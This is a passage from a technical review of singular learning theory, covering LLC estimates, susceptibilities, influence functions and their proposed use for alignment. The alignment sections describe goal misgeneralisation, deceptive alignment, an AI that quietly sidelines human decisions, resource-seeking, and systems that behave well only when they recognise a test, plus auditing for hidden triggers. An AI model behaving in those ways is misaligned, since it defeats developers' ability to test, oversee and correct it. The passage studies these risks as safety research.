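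The higher estimates on code are unlikely to mean a higher λ. Suppose no text is more than C times as common in the code as in the training data, and the network predicts both perfectly. The excess loss on code is then at most C times the excess loss on the training data, so the volume of good parameters cannot shrink at a faster rate on code, and λ cannot be higher. Ji and colleagues use the same argument to show that λ is equal under two distributions when each is bounded by a multiple of the other. The estimate can still rise, because more frequent induction patterns make the loss steeper in the directions that matter for them. It is also affected because a real network doesn't predict perfectly and its weights are not exactly at a minimum for code. The experiment therefore shows that the head matters more for code, but not that the head's solution is less degenerate.

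### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues also generated data with a one-layer transformer, which can predict simple multigrams but not those that require heads in different layers to work together. The heads' LLCs on these data at first resembled their LLCs on the full training data, but from about stage LM3 they were lower. The first-layer multigram heads were among those with the largest relative drop, which was surprising because removing them harmed multigram prediction throughout training.

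The researchers guessed that these heads were giving up simple multigrams and starting to pass information to the second layer. They tested this on a second-layer head that matches brackets, replacing the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with averages only where those outputs fed into the bracket head. By the end of training, this raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on unnested ones. A separate measure of how much one head reads from another also rose between the multigram heads of the two layers during LM4. The researchers call this cooperation the multigram circuit. They used the LLC curves to decide where to look, but the evidence for the circuit comes from the interventions.

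### Susceptibilities

The refined LLC needs a new sampling run for each data distribution. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from statistical physics that covers many distributions at once. Physicists find a material's magnetic susceptibility by applying a weak field and measuring how much the material magnetises. Similarly, the paper shifts the data distribution slightly and calculates how much the posterior average of a network property changes.

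Mix a small share h of another distribution q′ into the data, so that the distribution becomes (1−h)q + hq′. If L′ is the loss on q′ and ΔL = L′ − L, the loss on the mixture is L + hΔL. Let ψ(w) be the property of interest. Its posterior average, with the true loss in place of L_n, is

⟨ψ⟩_h = ∫ ψ exp(−nβ(L + hΔL)) φ dw / ∫ exp(−nβ(L + hΔL)) φ dw.

Differentiating either exponential with respect to h multiplies it by −nβΔL. By the quotient rule, the derivative at h = 0 is

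d⟨ψ⟩/dh = −nβ [⟨ψ ΔL⟩ − ⟨ψ⟩⟨ΔL⟩].

The expression in brackets is the covariance of ψ and ΔL. The susceptibility χ is the derivative divided by nβ, so

χ = −Cov(ψ, ΔL).

The covariance uses only the original posterior, so one can sample parameters once, record ψ and the losses on many kinds of data, and compute the response to each shift without retraining.

The two sides agree in a model with one parameter, w. Let L = w²/2 and L′ = (w−1)²/2, with a flat prior and ψ = w. The mixture has its minimum at w = h, so the posterior average of w changes at rate 1 with respect to h, and χ = 1/(nβ). On the other side, ΔL = 1/2 − w, so −Cov(w, ΔL) is the variance of w, which is also 1/(nβ).

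In practice, Baker and colleagues sample near the trained weights, using the same normal prior as for the LLC. The result describes how the average over that neighbourhood would shift, which may differ from the effect of retraining the network on the new data.

For a component C, ψ is the excess loss when only C's weights vary. The weight-refined LLC is based on the average of this quantity, so χ is roughly the rate at which the component's LLC changes as the data shift. This choice of ψ requires a separate set of samples for each component.

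The shift can be as small as a single token y after a single context x. Then ΔL = ℓ_xy − L, where ℓ_xy is the loss on that token. Baker and colleagues subtract each component's average susceptibility over tokens, then interpret the sign of the result. If it is negative, changes to C that make y less likely also tend to raise the overall loss, so C helps to predict y. If it is positive, changes to C that make y more likely tend to raise the overall loss, so C normally suppresses y.

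### Finding structure with susceptibilities

Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for all 16 heads of a two-layer model with three million parameters, using 20,000 tokens from each of several data sets. They put the values for each layer in a table, with a row for each token and a column for each head, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation.

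| Pattern | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Where words begin and end |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit against the other heads |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Matching brackets, less clearly |

In the second pattern, every head in the known induction circuit had a positive weight and all the remaining heads had negative weights. This held in four independently trained models. If the signs were random, the eight heads of one layer would separate this way once in 128 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Still, the induction circuit accounts for very little of the variance, and the researchers recognised it because earlier work had identified it.

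The per-token susceptibilities hardly correlate with the increase in loss when a head is removed. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the susceptibilities contain new information. They could also be a poor guide to what a head does for a particular prediction, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which is true.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracks susceptibilities during training in a model of the same kind and size. It uses UMAP, which plots high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The tokens form a long body that the paper compares to a serpent. Tokens that continue an induction pattern separate from the rest, and spacing tokens form a "fin". The fin is not visible in the first three principal components, and the paper suggests that it reflects information in later ones. UMAP can distort shapes, so the plot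 is better evidence of which tokens belong together than of the overall shape. In the same line of work, *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports, without relying on the plot, that susceptibilities to patterns such as induction start small and grow quickly as the model develops.

Gordon and colleagues moved on to Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, removed the dominant pattern common to all heads, and linked each token to its nearest neighbours. They then searched for groups of tokens with few links to tokens outside the group, and found 510 such clusters. They used UMAP only for illustration. A language model proposed a label for each cluster, which the researchers checked. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90 per cent of their tokens.

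The clusters depend on how a token is used as well as which token it is. An asterisk that means multiplication falls into different clusters from one that marks italics. The letters h, u, y, o and w share a cluster when they are variable names after a multiplication sign.

To explain the clusters, Gordon and colleagues break up the table of next-token probabilities into "modes", patterns that link groups of contexts to groups of continuations. A token's susceptibilities are then a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes, minus a constant, and the weights depend only on the data. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons therefore have similar susceptibilities. Tokens can also have similar susceptibilities because the model does not respond to what distinguishes them. Nobody can compute all the modes of real text, so the match between clusters and modes remains a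 hypothesis.

As an independent check, the researchers compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few features. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) matched a feature in Pythia-70M, a larger model with available features. A perfect match should not be expected, because each token belongs to one cluster but can activate several features. The clusters were also more cohesive than random groups in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. A new search in these larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters, although one would expect larger models to distinguish more patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder and distances are noisier in larger models. They say that the method has not been demonstrated on frontier models. George Wang and Murfet, who co-wrote the paper, have also worked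 on using susceptibilities in reverse, to choose training data that would change a model's structure.

### How one example affects another

An influence function estimates how the loss on one example would change if another example counted slightly more in training. The classical version multiplies the gradients of the two losses by the inverse of the Hessian. A singular model's Hessian may have no inverse, and inverting a large network's Hessian would be impractical anyway.

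*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the inverse with a posterior average. If the training example i gets weight β_i, the influence of i on a property ψ is the derivative of ⟨ψ⟩ with respect to β_i. The argument is the same as for susceptibilities, and it gives

influence of i on ψ = −Cov(ℓ_i, ψ),

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i. When ψ is the loss on another example j, the influence is −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j). If random changes to the weights tend to raise and lower both losses together, giving more weight to i lowers the average loss on j. Baker and colleagues note that this is a special case of a susceptibility.

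Suppose the overall loss is quadratic near the trained weights, with Hessian H, and each example's loss is roughly linear there, with gradient g_i. The localised posterior then has covariance (nβH + γI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, and the influence is

−g_iᵀ (nβH + γI)⁻¹ g_j.

Apart from the factor nβ, this is the classical formula with γ added to make the matrix invertible. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* likewise proves that the classical formula is the leading term for non-singular models. Sampling avoids inverting the matrix, and it can capture effects that this approximation misses if the samples move far enough from the trained weights.

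*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) applies the method to anomaly detection and calls the covariance computed from SGLD samples an unbiased estimate. The estimate is unbiased only if the samples follow the localised posterior, which nobody has proved for SGLD in deep networks.

### A comparison with a known circuit

Ji and colleagues compared the geometry of Pythia-1B with a bracket-matching circuit they had identified separately. The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each position separately. They measured all 144 of these components at each of the 154 published checkpoints.

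The model had to predict the next closing bracket in nested sequences with four types of bracket. At the end of training, it got 59.5 per cent of these predictions right. In most of its errors it predicted an opening bracket, which would usually have been legal too. Considering only the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first 86 per cent of the time.

Ji and colleagues identified the circuit by intervening on activations, without using any geometry. It has 26 components, which encode the brackets, keep track of those still open, retrieve the type needed, turn it into a closing bracket and shape the final prediction. Removing the directions that track open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions left it at about 60 per cent. They also measured the effect of ablating each component, which means setting its output to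 zero.

They measured the geometry by how far the disturbed model's predictions diverged from those of the undisturbed model. The trained weights are an exact minimum of this divergence, so the estimates cannot be negative. They accepted only disturbances that changed accuracy by at most two percentage points and kept the divergence below 0.02 nats. None of the 48 SGLD chains they ran with standard settings ended within these limits, and most of the resulting LLC estimates were negative. Keeping the chains within the limits would have required a γ of about 700,000, at which the loss has almost no effect on the samples. They therefore drew random disturbances directly and gave more weight to those with a low loss.

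Their simplest measure is the Fisher trace, the sum of the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix for one component's weights. It measures how fast the divergence rises, on average, under small random disturbances. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's Fisher trace correlated with changes in its ablation effect, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 after controlling for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step.

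| Measure of the component | Correlation with its own ablation effect | Correlation with the median ablation effect of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| LLC estimate at low temperature | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The first row shows that most of the correlation comes from a trend across the whole model, so the Fisher trace is a weak guide to what any one component does. The gain Fisher measures how strongly the predictions respond to slight scaling of a component's output. It is far more specific, but its success is less surprising because scaling an output down is a mild form of ablation.

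The low-temperature LLC estimate roughly counts the directions in which the loss is steep enough to matter. It followed ablation effects well in components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all in those inside it (0.09). The paper shows how this can happen with a model that predicts the value sθ with normal noise of variance 1, where the correct θ is 1. In this model, λ is 1/2 for every positive s, but setting θ to zero changes the predictions by a divergence of s²/2, which grows without limit as s increases. Similarly, a circuit component can become more important by amplifying what it already does, without gaining new constraints.

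At the final checkpoint, an LLC estimate ranked the 144 components in much the same order as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text with brackets, and was −0.18 among the attention heads alone. The natural-text test had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic test, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for it. The results also depend on how the researchers scaled the disturbances to the weights. They first scaled them to the typical size of the weights in each matrix, but when they used the same absolute size everywhere, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the synthetic text and 0.56 on the natural text.

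They also swapped groups of weights between neighbouring checkpoints to find out which weights had changed a component's Fisher trace. Weights in later parts of the network accounted for 44 per cent of the change, earlier weights for 35 per cent and the component's own weights for only 21 per cent. A single head's LLC curve can therefore move because other parts of the network have changed.

### Does the theory see more than curvature?

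Ji and colleagues also tested whether directions that λ registers but the Hessian misses, such as those where the loss rises like x⁴, matter in practice. For random disturbances of typical size r, the average divergence is

A r² + B r⁴ + smaller terms,

where A is half the Fisher trace and B collects the fourth-order effects. For one MLP at the final checkpoint, A is 0.506 and B is 1.215. With r = 0.1, a tenth of the weights' typical size, the second term adds 2.4 per cent to the first. With r = 0.025 it adds 0.15 per cent.

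This test alone is weak evidence, because any smooth function with some curvature looks quadratic from close enough. The researchers also examined lower temperatures, where samples avoid the steep directions and move mostly along the shallow ones. There too, the fourth-order part made up about 0.03 per cent of the LLC estimate for the typical component, and less than 0.33 per cent for nine out of ten components. Where predictions stay the same, the estimate depends almost entirely on the Fisher matrix.

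The challenge is a serious problem for claims that LLC estimates in large models reveal something the Hessian misses. It doesn't show that the LLC is redundant with the trace and the largest eigenvalue, the usual Hessian measures. The low-temperature estimate depends on all the eigenvalues, and in the table above it behaves differently from the trace. Hoogland and colleagues' regression model could be another example, since λ̂ kept falling while the trace and the largest eigenvalue rose. Completely flat directions also appear as zero eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix, so much of the degeneracy studied in singular learning theory is visible in curvature.

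The experiment did not measure λ itself. The estimate should level off as the temperature falls, but it kept growing about fourfold for each tenfold increase in nβ/γ. For a typical attention head, which has 2.1 million parameters, it was roughly 140 when this ratio was 10,000 and 2,150 when it was a million. The experiment would also have missed weak fourth-order directions. At the lowest temperature in the fourth-order test, a direction with loss 0.01x⁴ adds at most about 0.05 to the estimate, although it adds 1/4 to λ. Higher-order directions exist in some models with exact solutions, such as Varadarajan and colleagues' attention example, but it is not known whether trained language models have many of them.

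A defender of the theory can therefore argue that λ may still differ from half the Fisher rank in Pythia-1B. But directions too weak to affect these estimates also add almost nothing to the free energy until n is very large, so they may not matter at the data set sizes engineers use.

Estimates that leave the region do reflect something beyond curvature. Across training, the SGLD estimates of individual components correlated with B (0.50) but not with the Fisher trace (−0.07). They also rose as the model learned to represent the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket, which none of the local measures tracked. This last correlation was 0.46 for the values but 0.02 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so it may reflect two slow trends. SGLD curves could still be useful for finding stages of training, but in this model they describe how the loss behaves far from the trained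 weights, while λ is defined close to them.

Ji and colleagues also looked for joint effects of pairs of components that the Fisher matrix cannot explain. For each pair, they measured how the two components' effects on the output combine, and correlated this measure with the extra effect of ablating both. The median correlation was about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for other pairs. The difference appeared again on fresh inputs, but it is small. All their results come from one model and mainly one synthetic task.

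Some uses of degeneracy require only curvature. In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed using degeneracy to make networks easier to interpret. If one hidden unit's activation always equals the sum of two others', we can add any amount to the outgoing weights of those two and subtract the same amount from the outgoing weight of the first without changing the output. The Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue for this direction. They argued that such free directions obscure how a network works, and looked for a description of the network that does not depend on them. In follow-up experiments, their method found features that interacted more sparsely in small networks, but it brought no substantial improvement in language models.

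## The argument from free energy to alignment

Two networks that fit their training data equally well may have learned different goals. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers need a theory of which of them training will produce, and offers the free energy formula as a starting point. Murfet is a co-author, as are several people at Timaeus, a research organisation that has applied singular learning theory to AI safety since October 2023. The argument has five steps.

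1. Developers align models mainly by choosing the data and feedback that the models learn from.
2. The data shape the loss landscape, the landscape guides training, and training produces the network's internal structure.
3. Networks with equal training loss can have different internal structures, and so behave differently on new inputs.
4. Good results on a set of test inputs therefore give limited assurance about behaviour elsewhere.
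5. A theory that predicts structure from data would help developers to predict a model's behaviour and to choose it.

Most current alignment methods work through data. In fine-tuning, developers train a model further on examples of good behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Constitutional AI replaces many of these human judgements with an AI system's judgements, based on written principles. These principles still affect the weights only through the examples and scores produced from them. The argument does not cover filters and monitors around a finished model, because they do not change its weights.

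Most of the evidence that training data shapes a model's structure comes from small models. Deep linear networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first, and Hoogland and colleagues' small language model learned word pairs before induction. The architecture and the optimiser matter too, as Timaeus acknowledges in an early 2025 account of its plans.

Solutions with equal training loss can behave differently. In the earlier example with two inputs that are always equal in training, every solution with a + b = 1 fits, but these solutions give different outputs once the inputs differ. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues attribute such differences in real networks to internal algorithms, which they expect to be loose collections of partial programs and rules of thumb. If so, even someone who knows the structure well may struggle to predict what the network will do.

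Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of the steam engine to answer the objection that developers have come this far without a theory and may not need one. Engineers built the first engines by trial and error, but accidents multiplied as they raised pressures and temperatures, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. Advanced AI systems may likewise push the world into conditions far from their training data. The comparison is a reason to want some theory of generalisation, but not a reason to prefer singular learning theory to the alternatives.

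### How the free energy could favour the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal that its developers did not intend. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) cites such failures as an existing link between alignment and generalisation. Suppose developers reward a game-playing system for reaching a coin, and in every training level the coin lies at the exit. Even though the developers rewarded the right thing, the system may learn to reach the exit instead, so that when a new level has the coin somewhere else, it runs past the coin to the exit as skilfully as before.

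On the training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the exit" produce the same behaviour and the same loss. The posterior gives more weight to whichever has the lower λ, and adding more levels of the same kind only increases that weight.

Now suppose that a share p of the training levels separates the two goals, and that on each of these the exit-seeking solution loses c nats more than the coin-seeking one. The loss gap is ΔL = pc. If the exit-seeking solution has the lower λ, the two tie when n/log n = Δλ/(pc), or equivalently when the number of separating examples reaches

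np = Δλ log n / c.

With Δλ = 20 and c = 2, and leaving out the constant terms, this gives:

| Share of examples that separate the goals | Loss gap | Tie at n | Separating examples by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | never | none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 1.4 million | 142 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 117,000 | 117 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 9,100 | 91 |

The number of separating examples at the tie hardly changes, even though the total amount of data varies more than a hundredfold. By this calculation, a hundred well-chosen levels help a developer more than a million ordinary ones.

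The lower rows show the case that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues stress. The data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, because only that behaviour reaches the lowest possible loss, but with too few examples the posterior puts more probability on a simplified version. They expect the simplified version to be worse because human values involve many special rules, edge cases and fine distinctions, while a shortcut that fits most training examples can use fewer effective parameters. Engineers who compress a model to run on a phone or a robot also give up some accuracy for lower complexity, which could make the problem worse.

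Elliott and colleagues give a familiar example of a shortcut, in which a reward model trained on human preferences may learn that longer answers are better instead of learning what makes an answer good. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where a simple policy can have more posterior probability than a better but more complex one. They call a policy misaligned if its regret exceeds that of the best safe policy by more than an allowed amount. This definition counts mere incompetence as misalignment, and it misses the exit-seeking system, which has no regret in training.

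More serious possibilities have less evidence behind them, and nobody has measured λ for any of those described here. Gaining resources or control is useful for many goals, so a single policy of seeking them might be simpler to represent than many task-specific policies. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also describe a "Queen's dilemma", in which an AI system learns that human decisions are comparatively poor and sidelines people without openly contradicting them. In deceptive alignment, a system behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal.

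### What the argument still has to assume

The free energy formula has terms for losses and volumes but no term for whether a goal is good. Swapping the labels "intended" and "unintended" in the calculation above would not change any of the numbers. The worry therefore requires a separate reason to think that bad goals have lower λ. Skalse similarly argued that explaining good generalisation requires a separate reason to think that simple functions have lower λ.

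The aligned solution could also be the simpler one. A large language model has learned a great deal about honesty and human preferences before alignment training starts, so directing it towards them may take few extra constraints. A deceptive system has to keep track of when good behaviour is to its advantage, which may take more. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite the regression experiment of Carroll and colleagues to show that the trade-off occurs under SGD. The experiment supports that claim, but over most of the relevant range the simpler solution was the general method, which most developers would prefer to a memorised list.

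They also state, as a hypothesis, that SGD finds the parameters that the posterior prefers, with later training steps corresponding to larger n. One of the questions Levine (2026) poses to mathematicians in *Math for AI safety* is which algorithm training selects when several fit the data.

*An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) takes up a small part of this problem. It treats idealised training with uniform noise at temperature T, and asks how long the weights stay near a degenerate solution before they cross an ordinary mountain pass, or saddle, of height h in the loss. The volume law suggests the form of the answer. The posterior weight near the solution scales as T^λ (log 1/T)^(m−1) and the flow across the saddle as T^(d/2) exp(−h/T), so the average waiting time is proportional to

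T^(λ − d/2) (log 1/T)^(m−1) exp(h/T).

At T = 1/2,000, lowering λ by one multiplies the time training stays at a solution by about 2,000. Raising the saddle by 0.0038 has the same effect, so small differences in barrier height can outweigh differences in λ. The result does not address whether training finds that solution.

Many theorists of deep learning prefer to start from the training process. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a "learning mechanics" built from solvable models, limits such as infinite width, and simple empirical laws. For example, they cite work in which gradient descent on the full data set closely follows a smooth path that lowers the loss while penalising curvature. They think researchers in singular learning theory have the same goal but use different tools, and they would like the two groups to share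 methods. But they list as an open question whether deep learning minimises any precisely defined kind of complexity. They write that researchers have so far characterised its bias towards simple functions precisely only in very specific settings.

Watanabe has commented on alignment himself. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, describes three difficulties that singularities cause.

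- Many parameter settings compute the same function, so one can't check whether a network follows its designer's intention by reading its parameters. Treating equivalent settings as a single point doesn't help, because the surroundings of a singularity then generally have infinite dimension.
- Single parameters have no fixed meaning, so designers cannot express what they know through the prior.
- Bayesian phase transitions make faults in learning hard to diagnose, as noted earlier.

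He thinks all three need to be solved. He also considers degeneracy an advantage for a Bayesian learner, and does not propose λ as a measure of alignment.

### Warning of changes during training

To use developmental interpretability as a warning system, a developer would track the LLC during training, pause when it changed sharply, examine the model, and change the data if necessary.

But the LLC rises or falls in the same way whether a model learns a useful skill or a harmful one, and in a large model a worrying change may go unnoticed among many harmless ones. An alarm of this kind would mainly help researchers decide which checkpoints to study more closely.

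The compute required is another difficulty. Timaeus reported in early 2025 that it had scaled its methods to models with billions of parameters, and that a few hundred samples from a handful of chains often gave consistent measurements. Its rule of thumb was that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it. If one estimate takes 2,000 gradient steps at the training batch size, a hundred estimates during a run of a million steps would add 20 per cent to the compute, which a careful developer might accept. Separate estimates for each of 1,000 attention heads at the same hundred checkpoints would take 200 times as much compute as the training itself. Smaller batches and fewer checkpoints would reduce both figures.

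Measurements can be consistent but wrong. Timaeus wrote that its main concerns about tractability were gone, but a year later Ji and colleagues ran standard sampling chains on Pythia-1B, and all of them strayed too far from the trained weights.

Some critics doubt that anyone can understand large networks well enough to make them safe, and would rather put the effort into safeguards and policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that sparse autoencoders have already found interpretable structure in large language models, though they concede that we may never understand the models as well as safety requires. The sparse autoencoder results show that some interpretability is possible at scale, but the method does not depend on the free energy formula.

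### Auditing a model and its data

An auditor who found a harmful behaviour could use susceptibilities or Bayesian influence functions to search for the training data behind it.

In early 2025 Timaeus described two other kinds of audit. It planned "singular psychometrics" in partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. This would use the theory to tell whether a model passes a test by general skill or by memorising answers. Timaeus also wanted to measure how robust alignment training is against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), malicious fine-tuning and hidden triggers. Such a measure is needed because researchers have repeatedly found that a little further training can undo safety fine-tuning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the structures behind good behaviour may be more fragile than those behind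 capabilities when the data change.

All these measures depend on the data that the auditor supplies. An LLC estimated on levels with the coin at the exit may differ between a coin-seeking and an exit-seeking network, but the auditor couldn't tell from it which network is which. An auditor who thinks of levels where the coin lies elsewhere could estimate a data-refined LLC on them, but could also run the network on them and watch where it goes. The geometric measurement is worth making only if it reveals something about how the network reaches its answers that its behaviour on the same inputs does not.

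That could matter most for a system that behaves well because it recognises a test. At present, investigators rely heavily on what models write while they reason. Levine points out that researchers who studied the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, involving hundreds of AI agents, worked from transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Levine also notes that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. Sampling methods do not need this text, and they perturb the model's weights, whereas an ordinary test varies only the inputs.

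A simple model shows when this would help. Suppose a network multiplies a harmful output by a gate, max(0, g(x)), and the gate is closed on all the auditor's data. The weights that produce the harmful output then have no effect on any measured loss, so they add nothing to the LLC and have no susceptibility. If g(x) is far below zero, small changes to the gate's own weights have no effect either, and sampling cannot detect the behaviour. If g(x) is only just below zero on some inputs, random changes to the weights will sometimes open the gate, and the loss on those inputs will jump. A system that recognises tests must use some weights to do so, and these may affect its answers in ways that sampling can detect. The auditor would still have to work out what caused the unusual sensitivity.

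Timaeus planned one use of λ that requires no claim about goals or SGD. The value of λ might indicate how far a thief could compress a model's weights before copying them out of the developer's network. Engineers can check such estimates by compressing the weights themselves, as Urdshals and colleagues did with Pythia.

### Designing post-training

Post-training uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn a model trained on general text into an assistant. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want to make it a form of engineering in which developers know what structure each pattern in the data will produce. They call this "patterning" and compare it to writing, and interpretability to reading. *Patterning* (2026) develops the idea, using susceptibilities to link data to structure and treating the LLC as one of the quantities to control.

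According to the free energy formula, a developer can favour the intended solution either by adding examples on which the unintended solution does badly, as in the table above, or by changing the data so that the intended solution becomes more degenerate than the unintended one.

Relying on the large-n limit is a serious problem here, because post-training often uses far fewer examples than the original training. The pretrained weights also act much like a prior, since fine-tuning starts from them and usually stays near them. With little data, the constant terms that depend on the prior can decide the outcome. In the earlier example, they shifted the free energy difference by as much as 92 nats, which would take 46 separating examples to offset at 2 nats each.

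Researchers could avoid the limit by computing the free energy of a region at the actual n. The derivative of −log Z with respect to the inverse temperature β is the posterior average of nL_n(w), so they could sample at a series of inverse temperatures between β = 0 and β = 1, add up the averages, and include the region's share of the prior. Watanabe uses the same identity to derive his approximation at β = 1/log n. The method needs samplers that stay within the region at every temperature, which is hardest when β is small because the loss then has little effect on where they move.

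Reinforcement learning adds a further complication because the model's actions determine what data it sees next, so the examples are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think any theory of data and structure will have to solve this problem, since developers now use reinforcement learning for much more than the final stage of training.

Even a complete theory of this kind would not settle what behaviour to aim for. Murfet, Hoogland and others from Timaeus acknowledged this in June 2026, when they launched the nonprofit Resolution with Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and members of AISI's alignment team. They write in its founding post that singular learning theory might provide the knobs, meaning when to intervene in training, but not their settings. They hope to get the settings from scalable oversight, which helps people judge work too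 difficult for them to check alone, using methods such as debate between AI systems. Learning theory might help scalable oversight in return, since any safe equilibrium a debate has in theory is useless if training never reaches it in practice.

The founders aim for proofs that hold under stated assumptions about training, and for experiments that bring practice closer to those assumptions, rather than trying to prove guarantees for neural networks. They say that all of their research bets could fail, and that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. In early 2025 Timaeus hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within six to twelve months, so progress seems to have been slower than planned.

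### The risk of speeding up capabilities

A method for choosing data that produce a given structure would work for any skill, including dangerous ones. Simon and colleagues give practical gains as one reason to develop a theory of deep learning. They expect faster training, less tuning and better performance from the same compute and data, and they note that theory has already led to new optimisers and ways to transfer settings from small models to large ones. They also list safety benefits, such as clearer terms for regulation and a firmer basis for interpretability.

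Resolution's policy is to publish openly and quickly by default, after a review for dual use (results that could do harm as well as good). Such a review can hold back a specific method, but it is less effective against general understanding, which others can apply in ways the reviewers did not foresee. So far the risk from singular learning theory looks small because the theory has had little influence on how companies train their largest models. If patterning succeeds at that scale, it will bring both a benefit to alignment and a risk from faster progress. Which is larger will depend on whether developers were held back more by a lack of skill or by a lack of control over their models' goals.

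### Aligned-PAC, a different learning theory

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also treat alignment as a problem of generalisation, but they build on PAC learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the theory asks how many examples a learner needs to come close to the best possible loss with high probability. Their version, Aligned-PAC, replaces the single loss with a large collection of requirements. Each requirement has its own loss function ℓ, its own distribution D of situations and its own threshold τ for an acceptable average loss. The aim is to minimise

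P( average of ℓ over D > τ ),

the probability that the system violates a requirement drawn at random from the collection.

They illustrate this with a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. On a wide road, drivers vary slightly in where they steer, and a model can lower its average loss by predicting this harmless variation more accurately. Rare hazards contribute so little to the average that the model may handle them worse and still have a lower average loss. If handling hazards is a separate requirement, better imitation on ordinary roads cannot make up for collisions.

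Developers train on some requirements and test on others drawn independently. One of the theorems gives a sufficient test size. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1, and the developers want 95 per cent confidence that the test will expose any system that misses more than 1 per cent of requirements by over 0.1. It is enough to draw 600 requirements with 35 examples each, 21,000 examples in all, and to accept the system only if it passes every one. The result holds for any system that the developers fix before the test, whatever its size or internal structure.

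This guarantee is firmer than anything that follows from the free energy formula, since it needs no large-n limit and no assumption about SGD. It can do without them because it certifies a finished system against a collection of requirements and does not predict what a network will learn. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a network must be trained on before it satisfies new ones. They give a training method that repeatedly puts more weight on the requirements the system violates. Their proof that it works assumes that each round of ordinary training finds a nearly optimal model for the current weighting of the requirements.

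The guarantee also depends on which requirements are chosen. If every requirement in the collection uses levels with the coin at the exit, the exit-seeking system passes them all. The paper lists choosing a faithful collection as a main open problem and suggests that an AI system could help generate one, though that AI might share the blind spots of the system being tested. The guarantee also does not cover a system that can tell a test from real use, because the test situations are then no longer a fair sample of the situations that matter.

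## Experiments on controlling what a model learns

In 2026, researchers followed an agent's policy as its goal changed during training, steered small transformers towards a chosen algorithm, and reduced a reward model's preference for long answers. These experiments come closest to testing the argument that singular learning theory can help with alignment, although the researchers tried to control only harmless stand-ins for the behaviours that worry developers.

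### An agent that heads for the corner

Elliott and colleagues trained a network to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse earned γ^(T−1) for reaching the cheese in T steps, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and nothing if it ran out of time. In a fraction α of training episodes the cheese could be anywhere, and in the rest it was in the top-left corner. When α is small, a mouse that always heads for the corner does almost as well in training as one that looks for the cheese. There was the same kind of ambiguity in the training of the system that runs to the exit instead of the coin.

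Rewards do not come with a likelihood, so there is no ordinary posterior. Elliott and colleagues borrow a rule from control theory that makes probability proportional to exp(−cost), and they use regret as the cost. The posterior is then proportional to

φ(w) exp(−nG_n(w)),

where n is the number of episodes and G_n(w) estimates the regret of policy w from those episodes. Many of the episodes come from earlier versions of the policy. Each one therefore gets a weight, the probability of its actions under w divided by their probability under the policy that produced them. If the old policy chose each of three moves with probability 0.5 and w would choose each with probability 0.9, the episode counts 5.8 times.

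The free energy formula with G_n in place of L_n assumes that no episode can earn more than the best possible average from its starting position. This is true on the grid, where every move has a fixed result, provided the network can represent the best policy. If moves had random results, as on a slippery floor, a lucky episode could earn more than that average.

They derived two predictions before describing their experiments. The regret should fall in sudden drops between plateaus, and the LLC should rise at each drop. Other researchers had already seen deep reinforcement learning proceed in stages, so the LLC prediction is more informative. The predictions do not include when the drops would happen, because nobody knows how this posterior relates to SGD.

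The grid has only 14,520 possible positions of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate the regret exactly. They found several common phases.

| Phase | Policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is |
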